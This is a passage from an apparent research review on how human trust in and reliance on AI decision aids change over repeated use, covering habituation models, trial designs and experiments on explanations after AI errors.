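In a trial that shows advice on a random half of decisions, only half of the assisted decisions follow another assisted one. Their average accuracy is (62 + 74) / 2 = 68 percent, and the apparent effect is 0.12. The trial underestimates the long-run effect by a third because nobody in it gets fully used to the advice.

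Wang and Baiocchi's general formula gives the same result. In a long trial, the error is −(1 − p)(2a − 1)s, where p is the share of decisions with advice, a is the system's accuracy and s is the exposure increase. Here the error is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.06. The first decision has no predecessor, so a trial with T decisions per person gives an average of 0.12 − 0.06/T, or 0.118 for 28 decisions. Recruiting more people would not reduce the error. Showing advice in 90 percent of cases would reduce it to about 0.01, but would leave few unassisted decisions for comparison.

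Here, too, a study should measure more than correct decisions. The immediate, habituation and global effects are all positive, yet overreliance rises from 70 percent on first use to 90 percent.

### Three ways in which people might adapt

Wang and Baiocchi also model alert fatigue and calibrated reliance. Under alert fatigue, each wrong recommendation makes people less likely to agree with later advice, right or wrong. This can happen only where people quickly find out about the system's mistakes. Under calibrated reliance, exposure teaches people to tell good advice from bad, so they agree more with correct recommendations and less with wrong ones.

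The next table uses the same values for all three models, except that a decrease of 0.2 replaces the exposure increase for alert fatigue. All effects are in percentage points.

| Model | First-use effect | Long-run effect | Result from randomising half the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | +6 | +18 | +12 |
| Alert fatigue | +6 | +3.6 | +4.8 |
| Calibrated reliance | +6 | +26 | +16 |

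With alert fatigue, people agree with 50 percent of recommendations just after a wrong one and 70 percent otherwise, so they are right 59.6 percent of the time. With calibrated reliance, they come to accept 90 percent of correct recommendations and 50 percent of wrong ones, and their accuracy reaches 82 percent.

The first-use effect is identical in all three models, so it cannot be used to predict which of the three outcomes a system will have after long use. Randomising each decision ranks the three outcomes correctly but pulls every result towards the first-use effect. It underestimates the benefit if people develop automation bias or learn to judge the advice, and overestimates it if errors cause alert fatigue. The overestimate is largest for a system that is right 75 percent of the time, because a more accurate system causes less fatigue, and with a less accurate one it matters less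 whether people follow the advice.

Real habits probably take longer than one decision to form. If m is 0.99 in the automation-bias model, people need about 300 assisted decisions to develop 95 percent of the habit, or three working weeks at 20 cases a day. In a session of 28 decisions, people who always had advice would average 7.5 points more than people without it, although the long-run effect would still be 18 points.

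Wang and Baiocchi kept these models deliberately simple and included no skilling effect. But the models show that ordinary changes in behaviour can produce large errors.

Wang and Baiocchi also examine the decisions in which people switch from their own answer to the recommended one. In the automation-bias example, people switch in 10 percent of decisions on first use and 30 percent after long use. Switching leads to a correct decision 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent, for a net gain of 60 points per switch. Multiplying this gain by 10 and 30 percent gives the 6 and 18 points in the table. Habituation has therefore made people switch more often without making each switch more likely to be correct.

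This calculation assumes that advice never drives people away from an answer they would have chosen alone. The equivalent assumption for explanations would be that they never reduce agreement with a recommendation, which is hard to accept because one purpose of an explanation is to help people reject wrong advice. Researchers who study explanations should therefore be cautious about using this part of the framework.

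### A judge who saw every second risk score

Raji and Liu (2025) raised the same problem about a real experiment in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. Kosuke Imai and colleagues had tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment had one judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might disregard a score that is available in only half the cases, but might take it seriously if every file contained one.

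In the treatment-exposure model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation over their own view is b + a × (share of past cases with a score). Suppose b is 0.3, a is 0.4, and always following the recommendations would raise the use of cash bail by 20 percentage points. A judge with a score in every case would follow 70 percent of the recommendations they would otherwise reject, which would raise the use of cash bail by 14 points. A judge with a score in half the cases would follow only 50 percent, so the trial would show an increase of 10 points.

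Their capacity-constraint model reverses the direction of the error. In this model, a judge can respond to a limited number of high-risk warnings and pays less attention as they accumulate. A trial that shows only half of the scores produces fewer warnings, so the judge seems more responsive than they would be after full adoption. In another model, based on low trust, responsiveness falls as judges see more errors, much like Wang and Baiocchi's alert fatigue.

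Raji and Liu then used the trial's data to simulate several judges who followed these models. Under the treatment-exposure model, changing how the scores were distributed among judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The judges' responses were simulated, so this isn't evidence that the real judge reacted this way.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the score in one case affected decisions in later cases and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test compared different orders of cases while keeping the share of cases with scores the same. If the judge responded to the overall share, every order would produce nearly the same behaviour and the test would not detect the effect. They recommend randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges see a score every time and others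 never do.

### The stepped double wedge

Comparing judges who always see scores with judges who never do would measure the global effect, but it would not separate first use from habit. Wang and Baiocchi propose the stepped double wedge to separate them. It extends a design from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019), in which people start treatment at different times. The double wedge adds people who stop at different times, a group that always has assistance, and a group that never does.

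The researchers first divide the study into periods and randomly assign each person a schedule. The table shows a five-week study with 200 people, where 1 means a week with assistance. The group sizes come from Wang and Baiocchi's formulas, rounded to whole numbers.

| Schedule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
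| Start in week 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Start in week 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Start in week 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Start in week 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Stop in week 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Stop in week 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Stop in week 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Stop in week 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The system produces a recommendation for every case, even when the user can't see it, so that researchers can calculate agreement in every group. Each week, they compare people by their history of assistance so far. In week 3, 58 people have had assistance from the start, counting both the "always" group and those who will stop in week 4 or 5. Another 75 have never had it, including those who have yet to start. A further 20 are in their first week with assistance, and 14 are in their first week after stopping.

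Comparing the 20 new users with the 75 gives the immediate effect, and comparing the 58 with the 20 gives the habituation effect. Comparing the 58 with the 75 gives the global effect, and comparing the 14 with the 75 gives the skilling effect. The other 33 people started or stopped in week 2, so they don't fit any of the four histories in week 3. The researchers repeat the comparisons in weeks 4 and 5 with the groups that start and stop in those weeks.

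Wang and Baiocchi choose the group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error across the four effects, a criterion called "minimax." The "never" group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it.

In their version, each period is a single decision. Weekly periods are more practical in a workplace, but "first use" then means the first week. If an explanation attracts attention for only one afternoon, that attention will barely show in the weekly average.

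The design is expensive. In week 5, only the 25 people who always had assistance and the 30 who never had it contribute to the global effect. If the researchers had simply split all 200 into two equal groups, the margin of error would be about half as large. The skilling effect is harder still to measure. Suppose that people's weekly accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 7 points. Comparing the 18 people who stop in week 5 with the 30 who never started has a standard error of

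7 × √(1/18 + 1/30) ≈ 2.1 points

A skilling effect of −3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging the estimates from several weeks would make it easier to detect, but would hide any change in the effect between those weeks.

Randomising each decision sometimes estimates even the long-run benefit more accurately than the double wedge does. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and measured the typical error in the global effect, averaged over the whole trial. With automation bias and an exposure increase of 0.2, the double wedge was more accurate only with about 175 or more decision-makers. With an increase of 0.05, the threshold was about 3,700. With alert fatigue, it was about 5,800 even at the strongest setting they tried. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, so many researchers would estimate the global effect more accurately by randomising each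 decision, despite that design's bias. But randomising each decision offers no straightforward way to estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without assuming how behaviour develops.

Hospitals would also have to change how they assign assistance. Their trials often randomise patients, for example by whether a record number is odd or even, but a double wedge requires the software to store a schedule for each member of staff and track their place in it.

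### Simpler designs

Other designs need fewer groups, but each leaves out some of the comparisons.

| Design | What each person receives | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always-or-never | The same condition throughout | The global effect and its change over time |
| Crossover | One condition, then the other | The global effect before the switch; immediate and skilling effects after it, if no general trend intervenes |
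| Micro-randomised | A new random assignment at each opportunity | The effect of each prompt on people used to occasional prompts |
| Always-or-never with a shared final period | Different conditions, then the same one | The global effect, plus habituation or skilling at the end |

Always-or-never assignment is the most common design. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 124 of the 189 trials that randomised individual decision-makers used it. It gives the most precise estimate of the global effect for a given number of people. Researchers can follow this effect from week to week, but if it falls, they can't tell whether users became habituated or the immediate effect changed.

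In a crossover study, such as the one Lucic and colleagues planned for clinics in Brazil, every group experiences two conditions. Suppose researchers take measurements just before and just after the switch, and the scores match the percentages in the first table. Before the switch, the group that has long had assistance scores 73 percent and the unassisted group scores 70, a difference of 3 points. After it, the newly assisted group scores 78 percent and the group that just lost assistance scores 67, a difference of 11 points. The average difference is 7 points, more than twice the global effect of 3. A pause between conditions would help only if the habits faded during it. Researchers can avoid the false average by reporting the results before and after the switch separately.

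Micro-randomised trials use random assignment in daily life. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of phone messages that encouraged physical activity. Each evening, participants had a 50 percent chance of receiving no planning prompt and a 25 percent chance of receiving each of two kinds. The researchers counted each person's steps the next day. For separate activity suggestions, they counted steps in the 30 minutes after each opportunity to send one. They also asked whether the effects weakened during the study.

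Time2Stop, a trial of prompts to stop using a smartphone, used this design with explanations. A micro-randomised trial can show that a prompt works less well on day 40 than on day 2, because it compares prompts with no prompts on both days. But by day 40 everyone has seen many prompts. Without a group that has seen none, researchers can't tell whether familiarity caused the decline or whether the prompts would also have worked less well on a newcomer that day. Like randomising each decision, this design also measures the effect of occasional assistance, which may differ from the effect of constant assistance.

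### Lagged starts in online experiments

Technology companies faced the problem of habituation earlier because they test changes on very large numbers of users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people learn to ignore search advertisements or become more willing to click on them. Running a test for months didn't work well, because seasonal changes and system updates altered the direct effect of the advertisements by more than the slow change in behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure.

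One solution is a "post-period", in which both groups receive the same version after months of using different ones, so any remaining difference comes from their past exposure. This comparison measures the skilling effect if both groups return to the old version, and the habituation effect if both receive the new one. The drawback is that researchers learn nothing about either effect until the end of the study.

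Hohnhold and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside the main one. Every day, they randomly chose browsers, identified by cookies, from a large pool that almost always received the old version, and gave them the new version for that day only. They compared these browsers with ones that had been receiving the new version all along. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, so the difference in their behavior was the habituation effect, and the researchers could track it as it developed.

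In ten such experiments, which usually lasted about three months, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along roughly exponential curves. On smartphones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of advertisements by about half over two years, although a short test might have suggested that more advertisements would bring in more money. These results concern clicks on advertisements, so they are weak evidence of how quickly people get used to explanations.

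Large online experiments that identify users by cookie can lose track of people who delete the cookie or switch devices. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, published by Microsoft, lists unstable cookies among the problems of long tests, along with survivorship bias, which arises when researchers can measure only the users who remain. A workplace study can usually identify its users more reliably, but it can't draw new ones from a vast pool every day, and each employee can see an explanation for the first time only once.

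If few employees are available, researchers could keep only the last step of the double wedge. Suppose that 100 employees see recommendations with explanations and another 100 see recommendations alone for six months. In the final week, the researchers randomly choose half of each group and switch their condition. This produces four groups of 50, one for each history in the first table, so the researchers can calculate all four effects for that week. With the same variation in accuracy as before, the standard error of the skilling effect falls from 2.1 to 1.4 points. The researchers could still use all 200 people to measure the global effect in earlier weeks, but they would not learn whether habits found in the final week had formed in the first month or the fifth.

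## What happens to trust after the system makes an error?

When people see an AI system make a mistake, they usually trust it less, and their trust tends to recover as it gets later cases right. An explanation could reduce the loss of trust, speed up the recovery, or help the user spot and reject the wrong output. These benefits can conflict. For example, an explanation that makes a wrong answer look reasonable may prevent any loss of trust, but only because the user never notices the mistake.

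### A running record of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat a person's trust as a running record of how often the system has succeeded and failed. Their model uses a beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. The model's prediction of the person's trust is the average of the curve:

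trust = α / (α + β)

The starting values of α and β represent the person's trust before they have seen any results. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Guo and Yang estimate the starting values and both amounts separately for each person. For most people, a failure adds more to β than a success adds to α.

Suppose someone starts with 2 for both numbers, and that a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 3 to β.

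| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 18 further successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

The failure lowers trust by 0.15, whereas an eleventh success would have raised it by less than 0.01. The difference arises partly because failures have a larger weight and partly because trust is already high, which leaves little room for another success to raise it. Even with equal weights, a failure would have moved trust six times as far as a success.

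The number of successes needed to undo one failure is

(weight of a failure × α) / (weight of a success × β)

where α and β are the values just before the failure. Here it is (3 × 12) / (1 × 2) = 18. If the failure had come after 100 successes, trust would have dropped by only 0.03, but it would have taken 153 successes to make up the loss. A study that measured only the size of the drop would suggest that long experience protects trust, while one that measured only the recovery time would suggest the opposite.

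If the system's reliability stays constant, trust eventually settles. With these weights, it approaches 0.75 for a system that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.44 for one that is right 70 percent of the time. A trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, so a rating below the system's accuracy doesn't by itself mean that people trust too little.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. The model's predictions typically differed from the participants' ratings by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang also found three patterns of change in trust, which they called the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever.

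The model does not include explanations, but it helps separate their possible benefits. An explanation that made an error less damaging to trust would lower the weight of a failure, and one that made correct outputs more impressive would raise the weight of a success. Helping the user reject a wrong output does not correspond to either weight, because the record describes trust in the system as a whole, not in individual outputs. If the user accepts a wrong output without noticing the error, it counts as a success in their record.

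### Early and late errors

In the beta model, the final level of trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, so ten successes and one failure lead to a trust level of 0.71 in any order. Research on first impressions suggests that order matters.

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of how first impressions affect trust in AI. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who first saw correct predictions were more likely to overrely on the AI, while people who first saw wrong ones were more likely to disregard it and use their own judgement. In their 2020 study, people with knowledge of the subject were more sensitive to first impressions than laypeople, who usually overestimated the AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021) found that early accuracy led to higher trust.

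Kahr and colleagues (2023) found that trust in an AI adviser followed its performance and then tended to stabilise. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that varied the timing of errors. According to Wang and colleagues, early errors lowered both trust and reliance, but trust recovered quickly, and late errors did not necessarily lower reliance significantly. This result is milder than the one usually associated with Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who studied "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it typically does better than human judgement.

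Two less detailed sources disagree about the effect of an error's timing. *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, an Indiana University project summary, describes early mistakes as more damaging than late ones. In a student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated the AI as more trustworthy when the error came early, but timing made no significant difference to how closely they followed its advice.

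Part of the disagreement could come from when researchers measure trust. Suppose a system handles 20 cases and makes one mistake, on either the third or the eighteenth. With the weights used above, trust ends at 0.81 either way. But the average over the 20 cases is 0.68 with the early mistake and 0.81 with the late one, because the early mistake lowers nearly all the later ratings. Researchers who averaged the ratings would conclude that early errors do more damage, while those who measured trust only at the end would find no difference.

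### Three errors in a row at a baggage scanner

Wang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which tested the form of explanations, the type of error and how people received explanations. They recruited participants on Prolific and analysed the answers of 280 people, who screened X-ray images of 39 bags for objects such as guns and knives. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Participants didn't automatically learn the correct answer, but they could open a bag to check it, which delayed them by ten seconds.

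Some participants saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Others saw two similar objects from its training data, and a control group saw no explanation. For half the participants, the three errors were false alarms, in which the AI flagged a harmless bag, and for the other half they were misses, in which it overlooked a forbidden object.

When the AI made errors, people shown heatmaps agreed with it less often than people shown similar examples (odds ratio 0.30), and they made more correct decisions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At this ratio, if 30 percent of people shown similar examples had accepted a wrong output, about 11 percent of people shown heatmaps would have done so.

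This apparent third benefit comes from comparing one kind of explanation with another. Among the 121 people who saw either an explanation for every bag or none at all, decision accuracy did not differ significantly between heatmaps, examples and no explanation. Nor did the change in agreement when the errors began. The apparent benefit may therefore have come from the similar examples doing harm rather than the heatmaps helping. When the AI wrongly reported a knife, its examples were two real knives, which could make the report more believable without showing that the object in the bag was a knife.

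Participants' agreement with the AI returned to its earlier level over the last 24 bags with both kinds of explanation. This may be weak evidence about trust. In a pilot study, people without AI help got 91 percent of their decisions right, so many participants could see when the AI was wrong. Someone who judged every bag independently would disagree with the AI on its three errors and agree with it again afterwards, without any change in trust.

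The questionnaire does not show whether trust fully recovered after the errors, because participants gave no ratings just before or just after them. Most trust ratings were higher after the last bag than before the first, but trust can rise overall without fully recovering. In the beta model with the earlier weights, for example, trust would be 0.50 at the start, 0.88 after 12 successes, 0.56 after the three failures and 0.78 after the final 24 successes.

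After the errors, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more often than people who had seen false alarms, although a missed weapon is more dangerous. Only false alarms came with a heatmap or examples, while misses came with a sentence stating that the AI had found nothing suspicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more concrete explanations made the AI's faults easier to see, but people may also react differently to the two kinds of error.

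People who could request an explanation reported more trust than people who saw one for every bag (odds ratio 3.0), but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. This analysis left out 8 of the 79 people in the on-request groups because they had not viewed explanations both before and after the errors, so it may overstate how well the approach works for people with little interest in explanations. Participants also requested explanations less often after the errors, so an explanation available only on request may go unread when its designers hope it will restore trust.

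### Explanations that make errors more convincing

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) designed explanations that should have exposed the system's mistakes. In their online study, 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a post in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade, had affected the score.

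When a score was wrong, the bars in its chart were wrong too. One chart showed an applicant's grade and English skills as weaknesses, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen the mistake.

Participants' ratings were further from the algorithm's scores when those scores were wrong, differing by an average of 27 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 15 when they were right. But participants who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate.

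This effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Having a chart accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores. Still, the explanations didn't help people reject wrong outputs, and they didn't noticeably change reported trust. They did make people feel they understood the algorithm better, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

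Hunsicker and colleagues also asked participants after each applicant whether the score was what they had expected. Wrong scores were more surprising, and this surprise statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, but for less than half of accuracy's effect on the ratings. The researchers suggest that people also anchored on the algorithm's score and adjusted too little from it, even when it surprised them. The charts did not make wrong scores more surprising. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* also reports a role for expectations, using a computational model of people's decisions about deepfakes that linked their willingness to accept advice to how capable they expected the AI to be.

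### Different paths for different people

Average trust can hide the fact that some people's trust rises while others' falls. In *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 160 people to review news stories with an AI that made mistakes at regular intervals. One group saw only the AI's predictions, another saw a heatmap of important words, and a third saw how much each related article had contributed. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy one third and two thirds of the way through, and again at the end.

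| Path of estimated accuracy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Too high at first, then corrected | 36% |
| Rose throughout | 24% |
| Fell throughout | 21% |
| Stayed the same | 11% |
| Too low at first, then rose | 8% |

Three ratings provide little evidence about any one person's path. If people had moved the slider at random, the middle rating would have been the highest for a third of them, close to the share in the first row. But it would also have been the lowest for a third, and only 8 percent showed that pattern. Random answers therefore can't explain why overestimates were so much more common than underestimates.

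The paths differed significantly between the three groups. Most people with word heatmaps overestimated the AI before correcting themselves, while steady increases were more common in the other two groups. These results offer limited support for Mohseni and colleagues' conclusion that transparency helps people build appropriate trust, because the heatmap group overestimated the AI at first and the published results do not show whether anyone became better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

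### Good advice that looks wrong afterwards

In many decisions, good advice sometimes leads to a bad result by chance. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Each of 609 participants managed an imaginary bread shop and decided every day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 450 to 550 loaves for some participants, and from 50 to 950 for others. For 30 rounds, all but a control group could replace their own order with one recommended by an algorithm.

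Suppose the most profitable order is 600 loaves when demand varies between 50 and 950. Demand will differ from 600 by more than 50 loaves on 89 percent of days. If someone counted each of these days as a failure, the beta model would predict a fall in their trust towards 0.04, even though no better order was possible.

The real participants reacted less severely, but they did lose trust. After the experiment, people who faced widely varying demand rated their trust at 3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people with steadier demand. They still followed the advice more often overall, in 48 percent of rounds compared with 38 percent, perhaps because they had even less confidence in their own guesses. But their use of the advice fell by about one percentage point per round. This decline was costly, since following every recommendation would have raised their profits by about 27 percent.

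Explanations didn't prevent this underreliance. A description of the algorithm's purpose had no significant effect on how often people followed it. A step-by-step account of its calculations reduced use by about 7 percentage points, though this was only marginally significant, and both explanations together reduced it by about 9 points. Altintas and colleagues infer from participants' comments that seeing the steps led people to believe they could do the calculation better themselves. But only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm would have.

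The resistance weakened with repetition. The study's estimates imply that people given both explanations started about 15 percentage points below people given unexplained recommendations and finished about 4 points below. An experiment that stopped after five rounds would have measured the initial resistance but missed most of the later change.

Another group could compare the algorithm's total profit so far with their own but saw no explanation of how it worked. These participants rated their trust at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who received only the recommendations. A running total lets people weigh one bad day against many good ones, which an explanation of a single recommendation can't do. However, the researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so differences between the participants could account for part of the gap.

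### Repairing trust after an error

Designers can also try to restore trust after an error. Wang and colleagues list several methods that earlier researchers tried, including apologies, explanations of the mistake, and messages that the developers have updated the model. Other researchers let people edit the AI's outputs or showed them that it could learn from its mistakes.

Pareek (2024) notes that making a system more accurate often fails to restore trust to its previous level. Users must also be able to notice the improvement, which is difficult if they have less expertise in the subject than the AI. A person who judged the system by its complete record, as in the beta model, would keep counting failures from before the update, so their trust would remain too low for the improved system. But if the update had not fixed the fault, a reassuring message would make their trust too high.

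An explanation of a mistake also differs from one that accompanies an output, because someone must first know about the mistake. The explanations in the baggage and hiring experiments appeared while the user was still deciding, so they could in principle prevent a wrong decision. A later explanation can't change that decision, but it might help the user recognise a similar mistake next time.

### Explanations that depend on current trust

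Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to prevent bad decisions by choosing explanations based on how much the user currently trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. In each of 30 cases, participants made an initial decision, saw a simulated AI's advice with a confidence percentage, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

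Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) linked higher trust to greater acceptance of advice. Srinivasan and Thomason found the same pattern for good and bad advice. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8 percent if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

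The researchers therefore used two kinds of explanation, both written by a language model. Users saw reasons in favour of the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. Each experimental group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

| Current trust | Explanation | Change in reliance | Change in correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
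| Low | Reasons for the answer | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| High | Reasons against the answer | Overreliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

These results cover only cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed. Showing the same explanations all the time was less helpful, and constantly showing supporting reasons made doctors' decisions worse. Of the experiments described here, this one provides the clearest evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong outputs. It did not test whether the explanations restored trust.

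Some of the benefit may have come from extra time, because people who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The explanations could also have influenced who reached a given level of trust later in the session, so people with low trust in the two groups may have differed in more than the explanation they saw.

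The method also requires a current measure of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the interaction, for example from the AI's accuracy over the last five cases. The estimates correlated with users' actual ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51, and none reliably detected very low or very high trust. Guo and Yang had more success, partly because they could fit their model to each person's own ratings. An employer using adaptive explanations would therefore probably have to keep asking employees how much they trusted the system.

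In another test, a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, advised people on the science questions. Adapting its explanations reduced overreliance from 56 to 42 percent when trust was high, and underreliance from 65 to 44 percent when trust was low. The model was small even when it was released in 2024, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of current systems.

### Obvious errors in short sessions

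The experiments on explanations made errors, or apparent errors, much more frequent or noticeable than they would often be at work.

| Study | Wrong outputs | How users could judge an output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 of 39 | Look closely or open the bag | 29 minutes |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Read the CV | 13 minutes |
| Mohseni and colleagues | About a third | Read related articles | Until they had shared 12 true stories |
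| Altintas and colleagues | Mostly good advice with uncertain results | See the day's sales | 27 minutes |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 29–36% | See the answer after every case | 30 cases |

Wang and colleagues put the errors in easy images so that untrained people would notice them. This made a loss of trust more likely, but it also meant that people needed the explanations less. The experiment can't show whether a heatmap would be more useful when the object is hard to see, or more misleading because the user can't check it.

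Rare errors could also have little effect on trust. With the weights used above, a mistake that a user notices after 199 successes would lower trust only from 0.99 to 0.98.

But the model gives every failure the same weight, although one serious error might outweigh hundreds of successes. A wrong decision in the baggage experiment cost the participant a 15-cent bonus, whereas a real screener who let a gun through could endanger passengers.

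Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that immediate feedback is another artificial advantage. Without it, people have to judge the system partly by whether it agrees with them. A doctor who is wrong may count the AI's correct diagnosis as a failure. An explanation could then protect trust by showing the doctor what they had overlooked. This benefit is hard to detect when the correct answer appears seconds later anyway.

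Participants in these sessions also had to keep looking at the AI's outputs, so they kept seeing its successes. At work, someone who loses trust may stop consulting the system. In the first example, trust recovered after 18 successes. Someone handling 20 cases a day could see that many in less than a day by checking every output, but would need at least nine working days if they checked only one case in ten, and would never see them if they stopped using the system. A seven-day study with planted faults comes closer to these conditions, as do records of errors in real deployments.

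## How does trust develop over days and weeks of use?

An early attempt to follow trust in an AI system over time lasted only 60 to 90 minutes. For *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 postgraduate students and university staff to label the segments of an interview transcript. After participants had labelled three segments themselves, a program called AutoCoder labelled the rest, and they accepted or corrected its choices. One group also saw explanations, which listed the words and punctuation behind each label. At intervals, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the program to help with the remaining segments.

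Participants who received explanations trusted the program more and more until the middle of the task, and then their trust returned to its starting level. Trust fell among participants who received no explanations. Participants thought aloud as they worked. Those with explanations talked mainly about how well the program was doing, and they lost trust when its labels seemed to get worse. Those without explanations complained that they couldn't work out how it made its choices.

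Holliday and colleagues argue that a single questionnaire at the end would have missed these patterns and wrongly suggested that explanations had no effect. But they illustrate each pattern with only two participants, chosen for their informative comments, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The study gives good reason to measure trust repeatedly, but it is weak evidence about how explanations affect trust. It also can't show how trust changes when people return the next day.

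### Seven days with a learning assistant

Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people for seven working days. Each day, participants studied a text about an emerging technology and took a five-question quiz on it. An assistant called PLANT picked out the passages to read. Participants believed PLANT was automated, but the researchers had chosen the passages. The experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when most participants had little idea how such a system might work.

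Only 13 of 75 participants finished a pilot with one session a week for seven weeks. The researchers then shortened the study to seven days and replaced a prize draw with €35 plus a bonus for each correct quiz answer.

The main study had four groups. PLANT gave two groups good recommendations throughout and gave the other two a faulty recommendation on day 4. In each pair, one group could open a short description of how PLANT worked. The group that had this description and experienced the fault also received a message that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now fixed. This group could then open a display of the wrongly chosen passages and the ones PLANT should have chosen. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every quiz.

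| Group | People | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, explanations available | 37 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, no explanations | 52 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Fault on day 4, explanations available | 46 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault on day 4, no explanations | 36 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The fault reduced trust. On day 4, the groups that experienced it gave an average rating of 74, compared with 87 in the other groups, a statistically significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the first day, or at any time in the groups that never saw a fault.

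The evidence on recovery is harder to interpret. Zafari and colleagues hypothesized that trust would increase more with explanations during recovery. It rose by 11.4 points with explanations and by 3.9 points without them, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. However, they concluded that the data did not support their hypothesis because they compared ratings on day 5, which were higher with explanations but not significantly so (p = 0.19).

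This result is promising, but the message combined an explanation with an assurance that the problem was fixed, and the assurance alone might have worked just as well. The comparison also covers only the first day after the fault, so the group without explanations may have caught up by the end of the week.

Zafari and colleagues also describe a trend in which having explanations available made PLANT seem more trustworthy, even if participants never opened them. The main support comes from interviews and a focus group, where several participants said they would like explanations to be available even if they never read them. That preference need not affect how much they trust the system. The ratings offer little support. On day 3, before any fault, the average rating across all participants was 86.4 with explanations available and 85.8 without. The two groups that had explanations differed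 from each other by almost 6 points, although PLANT had behaved the same way for both up to then, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

### What trust depends on

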